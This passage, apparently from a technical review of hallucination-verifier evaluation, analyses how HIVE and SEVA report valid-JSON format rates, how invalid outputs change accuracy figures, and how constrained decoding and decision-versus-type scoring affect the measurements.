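The search for the first valid object could accept part of a broken record. HIVE's evidence field is a JSON object, `{"pairs": [...]}`, inside the larger one. If an output stopped halfway through the rationale, the outer object would never close, but the inner one would still be valid. Some search programs would return the inner object and count the output as a pass, even though that object contains no decision. The paper doesn't describe HIVE's script in enough detail to tell whether it does this. Requiring the object to contain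 the decision field would remove the risk.

### SEVA's unclear check

SEVA's format rate on the 1,590 claims in ClearFacts was 72% after supervised fine-tuning, or about 445 failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 74%. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded complete records, one table lists a format rate of 100% and another lists format errors of "<1%", which are compatible if the 100% is rounded. An error rate below 1% allows up to 15 failures. If there were no failures, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate would be 0.23%.

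What counts as a failure is harder to establish. Yuan and colleagues write that 28% of the fine-tuned model's outputs "fail JSON parsing". However, their example of a format error is this record:

`{"label": "Attributable", "confidence": 0.7}`

This output is valid JSON but lacks the evidence alignment and the reasoning chain, so it passes the "whole output" check and fails "fields present". The 28% may include both broken JSON and incomplete records, but the paper does not give the share of each.

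A program that uses the verifier can still read the label from an incomplete record, but may get nothing from broken JSON. The two faults also need different fixes, because missing fields suggest that the model has not learned the full schema, while a missing bracket or quotation mark is a syntax error.

It is also unclear how strict the check behind the 100% was. The error rates that Yuan and colleagues report after reinforcement learning imply about 855 "Not Attributable" labels on ClearFacts, but their breakdown of error types covers only 812. SEVA's schema requires an error type with every such label. If the other 43 records lacked a permitted type, about 2.7% of all outputs would fail a check for one. The two tables could come from different evaluation runs, so the mismatch doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to check the saved outputs.

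The team could run the verifier's outputs through the program that checked GPT-4o-mini's training records. If they added a rule for the error type, the program would give a much clearer valid-format rate.

### Why one verifier reached nearly 100% and the other 72%

The gap between the two rates looks surprising because both were measured after supervised fine-tuning on complete records. Differences between the checks may explain part of it. SEVA's example of a format error would pass HIVE's check, and if most of the 445 failures were incomplete records like that one, SEVA's rate under HIVE's check would be close to 100%.

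The amount of training probably matters too. HIVE's only failures came from the two verifiers with the least data, which trained on 6,130 NQOpenLike answers each. The other four trained on at least 48,902. But even the NQOpenLike verifiers failed on less than 1% of outputs, and SEVA's training set, at 4,992 records, was not much smaller than theirs. The number of updates to the model differs more, at about 940 for SEVA (three passes in batches of 16) and about 3,100 for HIVE on NQOpenLike.

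HIVE's record also has a more predictable shape, since most of it is copied pairs and template text. In SEVA, the model has to decide how many alignments and reasoning steps to write, and each one is an object in a list, with its own field names, commas and braces.

SEVA also copies passages from the claim and source into JSON strings. If a passage contains a double quotation mark, the model has to put a backslash before it. Otherwise, the string ends early and the whole record usually becomes invalid. HIVE's verifier copies only a short suspect span, so it has fewer chances to make this mistake.

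Length may not explain the failures well. Yuan and colleagues put one of their short examples at about 120 tokens, while HIVE's record probably takes around 170. But SEVA's records grow with the number of parts in the claim, so long claims could still cause many of the failures. The base models also differ in size, with 7 billion parameters for HIVE's verifier and 3 billion for this version of SEVA.

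No experiment separates these causes. The easiest first step would be to run the saved outputs of both systems through all five checks, because it requires no training. If SEVA's rate stayed near 72% under the "object found" check, the next step could be to train its 3-billion-parameter model on shorter records while keeping the claims and the number of updates fixed.

### What happens to the invalid outputs

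An accuracy figure also depends on how developers treat outputs that fail the check. They can drop these outputs, count them as wrong, count them as hallucinated, or rerun the verifier.

SEVA shows how much this can matter. After supervised fine-tuning, its reported accuracy on ClearFacts was 65.2%. The paper does not state whether this covers all 1,590 claims or only those with valid outputs. If it covers only the valid ones, the share of all claims for which the verifier returned a valid record with the right label is:

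0.72 × 65.2% ≈ 46.9%

The 65.2% accuracy seems to cover only valid responses. Yuan and colleagues write that about 35% of the valid responses have the wrong label, which matches that figure. Their confusion matrix, which compares predicted labels with reference labels, also lists format errors separately, and its rows add up to 100% without them. But if most format errors were incomplete records, the team could have read a label from nearly every output, and 65.2% might be the accuracy on all claims.

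The next table assumes that the 65.2% figure covers only valid outputs. It also assumes that failures are equally common for supported and unsupported claims, and that each new attempt has an independent 28% chance of failing.

| Treatment of invalid outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 65.2% |
| Count them as wrong | 46.9% |
| Count them as hallucinated | 59.9% |
| Allow three attempts, then count them as wrong | 63.8% |

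The choice would also change how much reinforcement learning appears to help. Reported accuracy rose 4.4 points, from 65.2% to 69.6%. If the 65.2% figure excludes invalid outputs, the gain for a user who needs a valid record every time would be about 23 points, mostly because the format improved.

Dropping invalid outputs measures how well the verifier judges when it writes a valid record. Counting them as wrong measures how often a user gets a usable and correct result, so it is the better default for comparing complete systems.

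Counting invalid outputs as "hallucinated" verdicts is cautious in deployment, because it sends the answer to a reviewer, but it is misleading as a measure of the verifier. Under the same assumptions, it would raise SEVA's recall on unsupported claims from 61.5% to 72.3% without any improvement in detection. It would also raise the share of supported claims wrongly flagged from 31.8% to 50.9%. On a dataset like HIVE's NQOpenLike, where more than 80% of answers are hallucinated, an invalid output would usually be scored as correct.

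Retries help only if the next attempt can differ. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt will normally produce the same broken record unless the retry changes the prompt or samples with some randomness. Failures may also cluster on long or unusual claims, in which case a calculation that assumes independent attempts would overstate the benefit of a third attempt. As Ray points out, retries can fix invalid JSON but not a wrong answer in a valid record.

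Judgements in invalid outputs can be as good as those in valid ones. Ray asked the three small models for JSON through the prompt alone, and recorded separately whether each output contained the right answer and whether the complete output was valid. On two-step arithmetic, 32.2% of outputs had the right answer and 33.0% were valid, but only 3.3% were both. Dropping the invalid outputs would therefore give an accuracy of 10%, although about 43% of the dropped outputs contained the right answer. Over all five tasks, 61.5% of outputs were valid, 19.7% had the right answer and 12.0% were both. Dropping invalid outputs can make a model look better or worse, depending on which outputs are invalid.

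HIVE appears to drop invalid outputs when calculating accuracy. Its reported decision accuracy for Dream's NQOpenLike answers is 83.88%, which matches 1,467 correct decisions out of the 1,749 valid outputs. No whole number of correct decisions out of all 1,752 outputs gives that figure, since 1,469 gives 83.85% and 1,470 gives 83.90%. The reported accuracy for LLaDA's answers similarly matches 1,449 out of 1,742. Counting the invalid outputs as wrong would lower each accuracy by less than half a percentage point, to 83.73% for Dream and 82.71% for LLaDA.

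Format failures affect HIVE's continuous score less, because it depends only on the decision, which is the first field in the record. If the JSON becomes invalid after that field, the score may still be available, so AUROC can include outputs that the accuracy figures leave out.

### How benchmarks of structured output count failures

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure format and content separately. They do not test hallucination verifiers, but their rules would transfer easily.

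*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a text, a question and a JSON schema, and compares its output with a reference record. The 5,000 main examples come from HotpotQA, which is also one of HIVE's datasets. In one example, the model has to list two film directors' nationalities and then decide whether they match. Another 209 examples use text from scanned documents, and 115 use meeting transcripts.

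The benchmark has two format measures. "JSON Parse Success" requires only that the output parses as JSON. "JSON Pass Rate" also requires the outermost value to be an object or list and the whole record to satisfy the schema. The validator can check for missing fields, wrong data types, and values that break the schema's restrictions.

If an output fails the stricter measure, all its content scores become zero. The main content score, "Value Accuracy", is the share of individual values that exactly match the reference. Singh and colleagues test 21 models with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,048 tokens. These are some of their results on the 5,000 main examples, with an added column that divides Value Accuracy by the pass rate to estimate accuracy among valid outputs:

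| Model | JSON Pass Rate | Value Accuracy | Value Accuracy among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 80.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B has the lowest Value Accuracy of all 21 models, more than ten points below GPT-5. When only valid outputs are counted, its accuracy is slightly higher than GPT-5's. Comparing the two figures shows that most of its disadvantage comes from format failures, although its valid outputs may be for easier examples.

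The separate failure counts help show why outputs failed. GPT-OSS-20B produced 659 outputs that did not parse, 13.2% of the total, so most of its failures were broken JSON. Six other models had no parsing failures. Across the 21 models, the median share of outputs that satisfied the schema was 97.5%, and 19 models had fewer than 2% parsing failures. For a typical model, at least some failures were therefore valid JSON that broke the schema.

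The rates also vary with the input. GPT-OSS-20B passed the format check 85.8% of the time on the main examples, 74.6% on scanned documents and 53.9% on meeting transcripts. Each rate therefore describes one model on one task, and a verifier that is reliable on short claims may be less reliable on long sources.

The benchmark has some limitations as a model for others. Its main tables give hard schemas three times the weight of easy ones, so the published pass rates are not the plain percentage of outputs that passed. It uses exact matching, so "United States" gets no credit when the reference is "American". One of the 21 models, Interfaze-Beta, appears to be from the developers' own company, which would give them an interest in the results.

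*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) counts an output as failed if it is empty, does not parse or has a fatal schema violation. Its document score multiplies the share of fully correct records by the share of outputs that did not fail. With 70% correct and 10% failed, the score is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. Failures lower the score twice, because a failed output already cannot count as correct. The score may suit a ranking, but it is harder to interpret than the two separate rates because it is not the share of anything.

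*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests software that enforces schemas, using about 9,600 schemas from real applications. Its compliance rate leaves out any schema the software openly rejects. A program that rejects 60 of 100 schemas and produces valid output for the other 40 therefore has a compliance rate of 100%, even though it handled only 40% of the schemas. The benchmark also reports coverage, the share of all schemas handled, and commercial services scored high on compliance but low on coverage. For a verifier with one fixed schema, the equivalent mistake would be to leave timeouts or refusals out of the denominator of the valid-format rate.

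The schema also affects the rate. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025), GPT-4o reached 84.47% on complex schemas, well below the rates of most models in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. The models and tasks differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of complexity, but it is a reason to check what each schema requires before comparing rates.

### What to report with the rate

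A reader needs several settings to interpret or reproduce a format rate. HIVE and SEVA document most of them:

| Setting | HIVE | SEVA |
|---|---|---|
| Check | A valid JSON object in the output | Unclear: parsing or required fields |
| Parser | Takes the first valid object | Not described for the evaluation |
| Sampling | Greedy | Greedy |
| Length limit | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Retries during evaluation | None described | None described |
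| Number of outputs | 1,752 to 17,794 per setting | 1,590 |
| Invalid outputs in the accuracy | Apparently dropped | Not stated |

Geng and colleagues describe the check more precisely, naming the validation library and the JSON Schema version. They report using greedy decoding and a single run, and they count a case as a failure if either preparing the schema or generating the output takes more than 40 seconds.

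An output that reaches the length limit usually ends in the middle of a record and so fails the format check. HIVE's limit of 256 tokens leaves room for a typical record of about 170, but a schema with longer explanations would need a higher limit. Developers can count how many failed outputs reached the limit, since raising it may fix those without further training.

The same model's valid-format rate can change with the sampling settings. SEVA's evaluation uses greedy decoding, but its reinforcement learning samples outputs at a temperature of 1.2 with a limit of 512 tokens. Yuan and colleagues estimate that 37% of the sampled outputs earn the binary reward, but a format rate of 72% and a label accuracy of 65% would give about 47%. If label accuracy was the same during sampling, the 37% estimate implies a format rate of about 57%. The higher temperature and shorter limit could explain the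 drop, but the training prompts also come from a different dataset, and the paper uses the 28% format failure rate for both evaluation and training.

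## Enforcing the format during generation

Training makes valid records more likely, but a trained verifier can still omit a brace or use an undefined error type. Constrained decoding prevents these errors by blocking, at each step, any token that could not lead to a valid record. This method needs no further training, but it does need control over how the software picks each token.

### From a schema to a mask

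The program first converts the schema into a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives. A text is valid if its characters lead from the start state to an accepting state. JSON in general can nest to any depth, which a finite number of states cannot track. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) points out that a particular schema limits the nesting, so a finite-state machine is enough.

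Models write tokens, and *SGLang* (2023) notes that these don't correspond one to one with characters. The type "factual_error" might begin with a token for "factual", "fact" or just "f", and the program has to allow all of them. Because the schema is fixed, the program can check the vocabulary against every state in advance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), looking up the allowed tokens then adds negligible time to each step.

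The generation loop, as Geng and colleagues set it out, has five steps:

1. Update the state with the text written so far.
2. Look up the allowed tokens (the mask).
3. Run the model to get a probability for every token.
4. Set the probability of each blocked token to zero and divide the others by their sum, Z.
5. Pick a token and append it, or stop if it is the end token.

Suppose a verifier's schema has only a decision and a type, with HIVE's codes and its rule that "none" goes only with a correct answer. The program forces the opening `{"decision": `, and the model then has to choose. These probabilities are invented, and for simplicity each type counts as one token:

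| Field | Next token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Decision | 1 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Decision | Anything else | 0.20 | 0 |
| Type, after decision 0 | wrong_name | 0.50 | 0 |
| Type, after decision 0 | factual_error | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Type, after decision 0 | incomplete | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Type, after decision 0 | The four other error types | 0.08 | 0.20 |
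| Type, after decision 0 | none | 0.06 | 0 |
| Type, after decision 0 | Anything else | 0.04 | 0 |

Z is 0.80 for the decision and 0.40 for the type. The mask changes the most likely type from "wrong_name", which is not on the list, to "factual_error".

When the schema allows only one next token, the program can add it without running the model, as *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains. This could make HIVE much faster, because most of each record consists of step-layer pairs and field names that are already known.

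Neither HIVE nor SEVA seems to use constrained decoding. Zhao and colleagues call HIVE's output "schema-constrained", but they don't describe a token mask, and their script has to search the output for a valid JSON object.

### What the mask guarantees

If the software supports all the rules in the schema, a finished record will have correct syntax, every required field and only permitted values. Its contents can still be wrong. The mask restricts the decision to 0 or 1 but cannot determine which is right, and an evidence field that accepts any text can contain an invented quotation.

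The mask also can't ensure that the record is finished before the length limit. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested open models with a limit of 600 reasoning tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only 88.4% of Qwen3.5-2B's constrained JSON outputs parsed, probably because many of the others reached the length limit before they were complete.

Repetition can cause the same problem. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, one judge model with a very small reasoning budget sometimes repeated itself until it reached the output limit. Enforcing a schema removed nearly all of its parsing errors. The schema still allows repetition inside a text field, which breaks the JSON only when the output is cut off, so the paper suggests that enforcing the schema also made the model less likely to repeat itself. Limiting the length of each text field would be more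 dependable.

Fields agree with each other only if the schema requires it, and requiring it has a drawback. Suppose a verifier gives decision 1 (correct) a probability of 60%, but after writing 1 it would name an error type 90% of the time and write "none" only 10% of the time. After decision 0, it would name an error type 95% of the time. The probabilities of the two kinds of consistent record are then:

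- Correct, with type "none": 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06
- Hallucinated, with an error type: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

Of the consistent records this verifier would write, 86% have the decision "hallucinated". But the mask blocks the error types only after the model has written the decision, so 60% of the constrained records will have the decision "correct". Without the agreement rule, many of those records would contain an obvious contradiction, so a program could send them to a reviewer.

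*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this kind of masking as myopic. Grammar-aligned decoding methods try to sample valid records in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. Doing this exactly is intractable in general, but HIVE's schema allows only seven combinations of decision and type, so a program could score all seven and pick the most likely.

### What the mask does to the measurements

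With a mask, the valid-format rate approaches 100% regardless of what the model has learned. In Lee and colleagues' tests of six open models, masking raised the average rate from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Developers who use a mask should therefore also report the rate without it.

SEVA's rise from 72% to 100% apparently came from training, but a mask could probably have produced most of it without reinforcement learning. Running the supervised fine-tuned verifier with a mask would show how many of its broken records become correct judgements, and therefore how much of the later improvement needed reinforcement learning.

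With greedy decoding, a mask cannot change an output that already follows the schema. The most probable token at each step was allowed, so it is still the most probable after the mask removes the disallowed tokens. For HIVE, a mask would therefore change only the 13 outputs with no valid JSON object and any others that break its schema. For SEVA after supervised fine-tuning, a mask would change the roughly 445 failures on ClearFacts.

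This holds only if the mask accepts the format that the model learned. If the training records have a space after each comma and the mask forbids it, the mask will interfere with every record. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) uses "intervention" to mean a mask rejecting the token that the model would have chosen. Counting interventions is a simple way to find such mismatches.

Dividing by Z can also hide a problem with the decision. If the model gives 0 a probability of 0.60 and 1 a probability of 0.20, the mask turns these into 75% and 25%. Probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 produce the same result, even though the model put 99.92% of its probability on tokens other than 0 and 1 and may have been about to write a refusal or a different field.

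HIVE's continuous hallucination score has the same limitation even without a mask, because Zhao and colleagues calculate it only from the model's scores for the two digits. Saving Z for the decision token would reveal these cases.

### Whether format restrictions reduce accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the debate by comparing free text with structured output on five models that are now old. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in free text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. These drops came from prompt instructions alone, without a mask.

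JSON mode, a setting that forces the model to output valid JSON, did especially badly on a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response, so field order could explain much of its poor performance. On four classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a separate re-examination, agrees that poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of an AI parser explain most of the Llama results. But it still argues that structured output can reduce performance.

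Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 already showed one before the mask was added.

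Three of the four commercial models in the same study lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But one of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59.4 points lower on mathematics when the software enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. With enforced JSON, it scored 2.2 points higher than in free text.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about masks. They prove that if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer, masking cannot lower the probability of that answer:

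P_masked(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(correct answer)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by their product cannot lower the probability. But wrong answers that fit the schema can become more likely too. In the proof, an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, even if a person could easily read it.

That rule accounts for much of the benefit in some of their experiments. On GSM8K, constraints raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy in JSON from 42.1% to 71.8%, while the share of outputs that parsed rose from 58.7% to 99.9%. Dividing accuracy by the parse rate gives about 72% in both cases, so almost all of the gain came from more outputs parsing. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, tried to recover answers from outputs that didn't parse, which reduces how much a mask can improve accuracy.

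*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a much larger loss from enforcement. Masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas asking for JSON changed it by −5.7 to +3.4 points. If the models used greedy decoding, the mask can have hurt only outputs that would otherwise have broken the format. The 25.3-point drop would then mean that many of those outputs contained readable, correct answers, or that the mask was faulty. Developers should therefore test the mask on their own model before relying on it.

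### Evidence from classification

Most of these experiments involve mathematics or puzzles, where a model needs room to work out the answer. A verifier's decision is closer to classification, so the most relevant test is a small one by Nguyen and colleagues. They asked models to label film reviews as positive or negative, first without a mask and then with a mask that allowed only those two labels. In a third condition, the prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad".

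| Model | Accuracy without a mask | Change with requested labels only (points) | Change with substitutes only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | 0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 0 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6% | 0 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6% | +0.2 | −8.8 |

Enforcing the requested labels made almost no difference, but forcing the models to use other words lowered their scores by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. Scores could drop similarly for a verifier trained to write "factual_error" if a developer renamed that type in the schema without retraining the model.

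Lee and colleagues' science questions, which have four answer choices, are another partial comparison. Only 7 of 48 comparisons on these questions showed a significant effect, compared with 41 of 48 on mathematics. But the science set has only 198 questions, so moderate losses are hard to detect. Qwen3-8B still lost 7.6 points when the prompt asked for JSON.

None of these experiments uses a verifier fine-tuned on its own record format. Such a verifier has already learned to answer in that format instead of free text, so I expect a smaller loss from the format, but only a test with and without the mask on the same claims could confirm that.

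### Choosing between the options

| Option | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | Complete target records and a training run | Some records are still invalid, perhaps more on unfamiliar inputs |
| Mask alone | Control over decoding and a prompt that describes the fields | Valid records may have poor contents |
| Training and a mask | Both of the above, with matching formats | Wrong judgements remain, and contradictions may be harder to see |
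| Free reasoning, then a masked record | Extra tokens and time, sometimes a second model call | The record may not match the reasoning |

HIVE almost always writes valid JSON already, so a mask would mainly protect against rare failures. SEVA's supervised fine-tuned version could gain much more from one. A mask without training is useful for a prototype, but the prompt still has to describe the format. Lee and colleagues left out the setup with a mask and no format instructions because it produced incoherent output.

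A model can reason freely before producing a masked record in two ways. It can answer in ordinary text, which a second call converts into a record, or it can think before writing a single structured answer. Lee and colleagues compared both methods with writing the structured answer directly. Across 72 comparisons, the two-call method significantly improved accuracy in 42 and reduced it in 2, while thinking first improved it in 43 but reduced it in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, and Tam and colleagues found that it occasionally introduces new errors.

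The other version, from *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that normally ends its answer, and the mask applies from then on. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored 77.8% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 71.8% when it had to reason inside a JSON field. The switch added fewer than 15 tokens.

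How much a verifier benefits from reasoning in free text likely depends on the task. SEVA already writes its alignments and reasoning steps before the label, so moving them into free text might help less than it does in mathematics. HIVE writes its decision first and has more room to change, but reasoning beforehand could push the decision probabilities close to 0 or 1, making its continuous score less useful for ranking answers. In both systems, a program should check that the verdict in the free text matches the decision in the record, because the mask accepts either value.

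## Separating the accuracy of the decision from the accuracy of the type

A verifier can correctly judge that an answer is hallucinated but give the wrong type of error. A single accuracy figure for the whole record would not show which field was wrong, so developers score the decision and the type separately.

### Ten answers and four measures

The ten answers below are invented. The types come from HIVE's list, and the verifier flags an answer whenever it assigns it any type other than "none".

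| Question | Answer under test | Reference type | Verifier's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra | none | none |
| Who painted *Guernica*? | Picasso | none | none |
| Largest planet? | Jupiter | none | none |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Mary Ann Evans | none | factual_error |
| When did the Titanic sink? | 1915 | factual_error | factual_error |
| Capital of Canada? | Toronto | factual_error | factual_error |
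| Which two countries share Hispaniola? | Haiti and Cuba | factual_error | incomplete |
| On what date was Lincoln born? | February 1809 | incomplete | factual_error |
| Longest river in Africa? | Kilimanjaro is the highest mountain | irrelevant | factual_error |
| Chemical symbol for silver? | Au | factual_error | none |

The verifier gets eight decisions right. It wrongly flags Mary Ann Evans, which was George Eliot's real name, and fails to flag an incorrect symbol for silver. For Hispaniola, Lincoln and the river, it correctly flags the answer but gives the wrong type.

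| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Right decisions / all answers | 8/10 = 80% |
| Type accuracy | Right types, including "none" / all answers | 5/10 = 50% |
| Conditional type accuracy | Caught hallucinations with the right type / caught hallucinations | 2/5 = 40% |
| Macro-F1 over types | Average of the F1 scores for each type | 30% |

For each type k, the F1 score is:

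F1ₖ = 2TPₖ / (2TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ)

TPₖ counts the answers of type k that the verifier labels as k, FPₖ the other answers that it labels as k, and FNₖ the answers of type k that it labels as something else. In the example, "none" scores 0.75, factual errors score 0.44, and the other two types score 0. The average over K types is:

Macro-F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_K) / K

Macro-F1 gives a rare type as much weight as a common one, so a verifier that labels everything a factual error gets a low score. The score also depends on which types are included in the average. Three of HIVE's seven types don't occur in the example, and counting each of them as 0 would lower the result from 30% to 17%.

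### HIVE's decisions and a program that flags everything

Zhao and colleagues report decision accuracy and type accuracy in all six settings. The hallucination rate is a useful baseline for decision accuracy, because a program that flagged every answer would have an accuracy equal to that rate. The rates in this table cover each whole dataset, because the paper doesn't give them for the test sets alone.

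| Setting | Flag every answer | HIVE's decision accuracy | Lead in points | HIVE's type accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, HotpotQA | 77.51% | 86.46% | 8.95 | 66.24% |
| Dream, NQOpenLike | 82.58% | 83.88% | 1.30 | 61.52% |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 61.40% | 85.29% | 23.89 | 69.76% |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 75.43% | 86.49% | 11.06 | 70.82% |
| LLaDA, NQOpenLike | 82.84% | 83.18% | 0.34 | 67.39% |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 64.26% | 84.55% | 20.29 | 72.43% |

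HIVE's decision accuracy varies by only about three points, but its lead over the baseline ranges from almost zero to 24 points. The NQOpenLike test set has 1,752 answers, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and neither of HIVE's leads on it is clear evidence of an improvement. If invalid outputs counted as wrong, HIVE's accuracy on LLaDA's NQOpenLike answers would be 82.71%, slightly below the baseline.

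HIVE can still distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones to some extent. Its AUROC is about 86% for both diffusion models on NQOpenLike, compared with 50% for a program that flags every answer. But passing an answer as correct raises accuracy only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and with more than 80% of answers hallucinated, the verifier may seldom have enough evidence for that.

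Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is less sensitive to the mix of answers. Specificity is the share of correct answers that the verifier judges correct. A program that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is always 50%. HIVE scores between 77.77% and 83.63% on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Zhao and colleagues don't report balanced accuracy for NQOpenLike, where it would be most useful.

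They also report AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Random scores get an AUPRC close to the hallucination rate, so this measure needs its own baseline. On Dream's answers, HIVE has a higher AUPRC for NQOpenLike (96.60%) than for TriviaQA (95.37%), although its AUROC is almost seven points lower for NQOpenLike. This is probably because NQOpenLike has a higher hallucination rate.

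### A score in place of a yes-or-no decision

Just before HIVE writes its decision, 0 for hallucinated or 1 for correct, the model has a raw score, called a logit, for each digit. The decision-logit score turns these two logits into a number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

Here z₀ is the logit for 0 and z₁ is the logit for 1. If z₁ is 0.6, the score is 0.80 when z₀ is 2.0 and 0.52 when z₀ is 0.7. The verifier writes 0 in both cases, but the score shows that the second decision was nearly even.

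AUROC measures how well a verifier ranks answers, so it benefits from this extra detail. Suppose two hallucinated answers have scores of 0.95 and 0.55, and two correct answers have scores of 0.52 and 0.10. Both hallucinated answers rank above both correct ones, so the AUROC is 100%. The written digits would mark three of the four answers as hallucinated, including a correct one, and wouldn't show that a threshold of 0.53 separates the answers perfectly.

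Calculating an AUROC from hard decisions, with each tie counted as half a win, just gives the balanced accuracy. On Dream's TriviaQA answers, that would be 82.69% for the written digit, compared with 92.36% for the score.

To turn the score back into a decision, a developer has to choose a threshold. Zhao and colleagues try thresholds on the validation data, keep the one with the highest F1 and apply it unchanged to the test data. Choosing it on the test data would make the results look better than they would be on new answers. On Dream's TriviaQA answers, the threshold performed slightly better than the digit:

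| Readout | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the validation threshold | 87.76% | 83.63% | 78.53% |
| Written digit | 86.53% | 82.69% | 77.95% |

The score's larger benefit is that developers can move the threshold. A service that can review only a few answers might flag those scoring above 0.9, while one that must catch nearly every error might set the threshold at 0.2.

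Maximising F1 can produce an unhelpful threshold when hallucinations are common. If a fraction h of the answers are hallucinated, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 2h/(1 + h), which is 76.1% for Dream on TriviaQA. One of HIVE's baselines, which scores answers by their perplexity, reached its best F1 there, 76.04%, by flagging practically every answer, and its specificity was 0.00%.

The evaluation software for HIVE also supports Youden's method, which maximises recall plus specificity and would avoid this outcome, but the main results don't use it. If the harm from each missed error and each false alarm is known, choosing the threshold that minimises total harm on the validation data would be better still.

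It is unclear whether the decision accuracies in the six settings come from the written digit or from the score. For Dream on TriviaQA, the accuracy in the structured-output results is 85.29%, which matches the ablation result for the score rather than the 84.94% for the digit. But HIVE appears to drop invalid records from its accuracy, which would make more sense if the evaluation read the digit from the record.

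Neither reported accuracy quite matches the recall and specificity in its row. At a hallucination rate of 61.40%, these imply an accuracy of about 84.8% for the score and 83.8% for the digit. The gaps are too small to affect HIVE's large lead on TriviaQA, but a half-point difference between two readouts means little if the published figures are inconsistent by as much.

### What type accuracy includes

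HIVE's type accuracy ranges from 61.52% to 72.43%, well below its decision accuracy in every setting. If each record is consistent, a right type implies a right decision, so the difference between the two accuracies is the share of answers with the right decision but the wrong type. This share ranges from 12% for LLaDA on TriviaQA to 22% for Dream on NQOpenLike.

A fair baseline for predicting the type would always choose the most common one, but Zhao and colleagues don't publish the share of each type. Factual errors are probably the most common, because any contradiction of the gold answer counts as one under the judge's rules.

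Even without those shares, we can calculate how common one error type would have to be for a program that always gives that type to match HIVE's type accuracy. For Dream on NQOpenLike, it would have to make up 61.52/82.58, or about 74%, of the hallucinated answers. If factual errors were more common than that, labelling every answer "factual_error" would give a higher type accuracy than HIVE.

The equivalent figure is 81% for LLaDA on NQOpenLike, 85% for Dream on HotpotQA and 94% for LLaDA on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, always giving the same error type could not match HIVE, because HIVE's type accuracy is higher than the hallucination rate.

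Much of HIVE's advantage on TriviaQA comes from correct answers, though. When the verifier passes a correct answer, it also writes the type "none", which counts as a right type even though the verifier didn't have to diagnose anything. A harder baseline to beat would keep HIVE's decisions but label every flagged answer "factual_error". It would earn the same points for those correct answers, and the type counts would be enough to estimate its score.

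### Estimating how often HIVE diagnoses errors correctly

The published rates make it possible to separate the two sources of type accuracy. Let h be the hallucination rate, S the specificity, R the recall and C the conditional type accuracy. For consistent records:

Decision accuracy = (1 − h)S + hR

Type accuracy = (1 − h)S + hRC

For Dream on TriviaQA, h is 61.40% and S is 78.53%. Recall isn't reported, but the balanced accuracy of 83.63% implies that it is 88.73%. The estimate then takes four steps:

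1. Correct answers passed as correct make up 0.386 × 0.7853, or 30.3% of all answers.
2. Subtracting these from the type accuracy leaves 69.76 − 30.3, or about 39.4 points for hallucinated answers with the right type.
3. Hallucinated answers are 61.4% of the total, so about 64% of them receive the right type.
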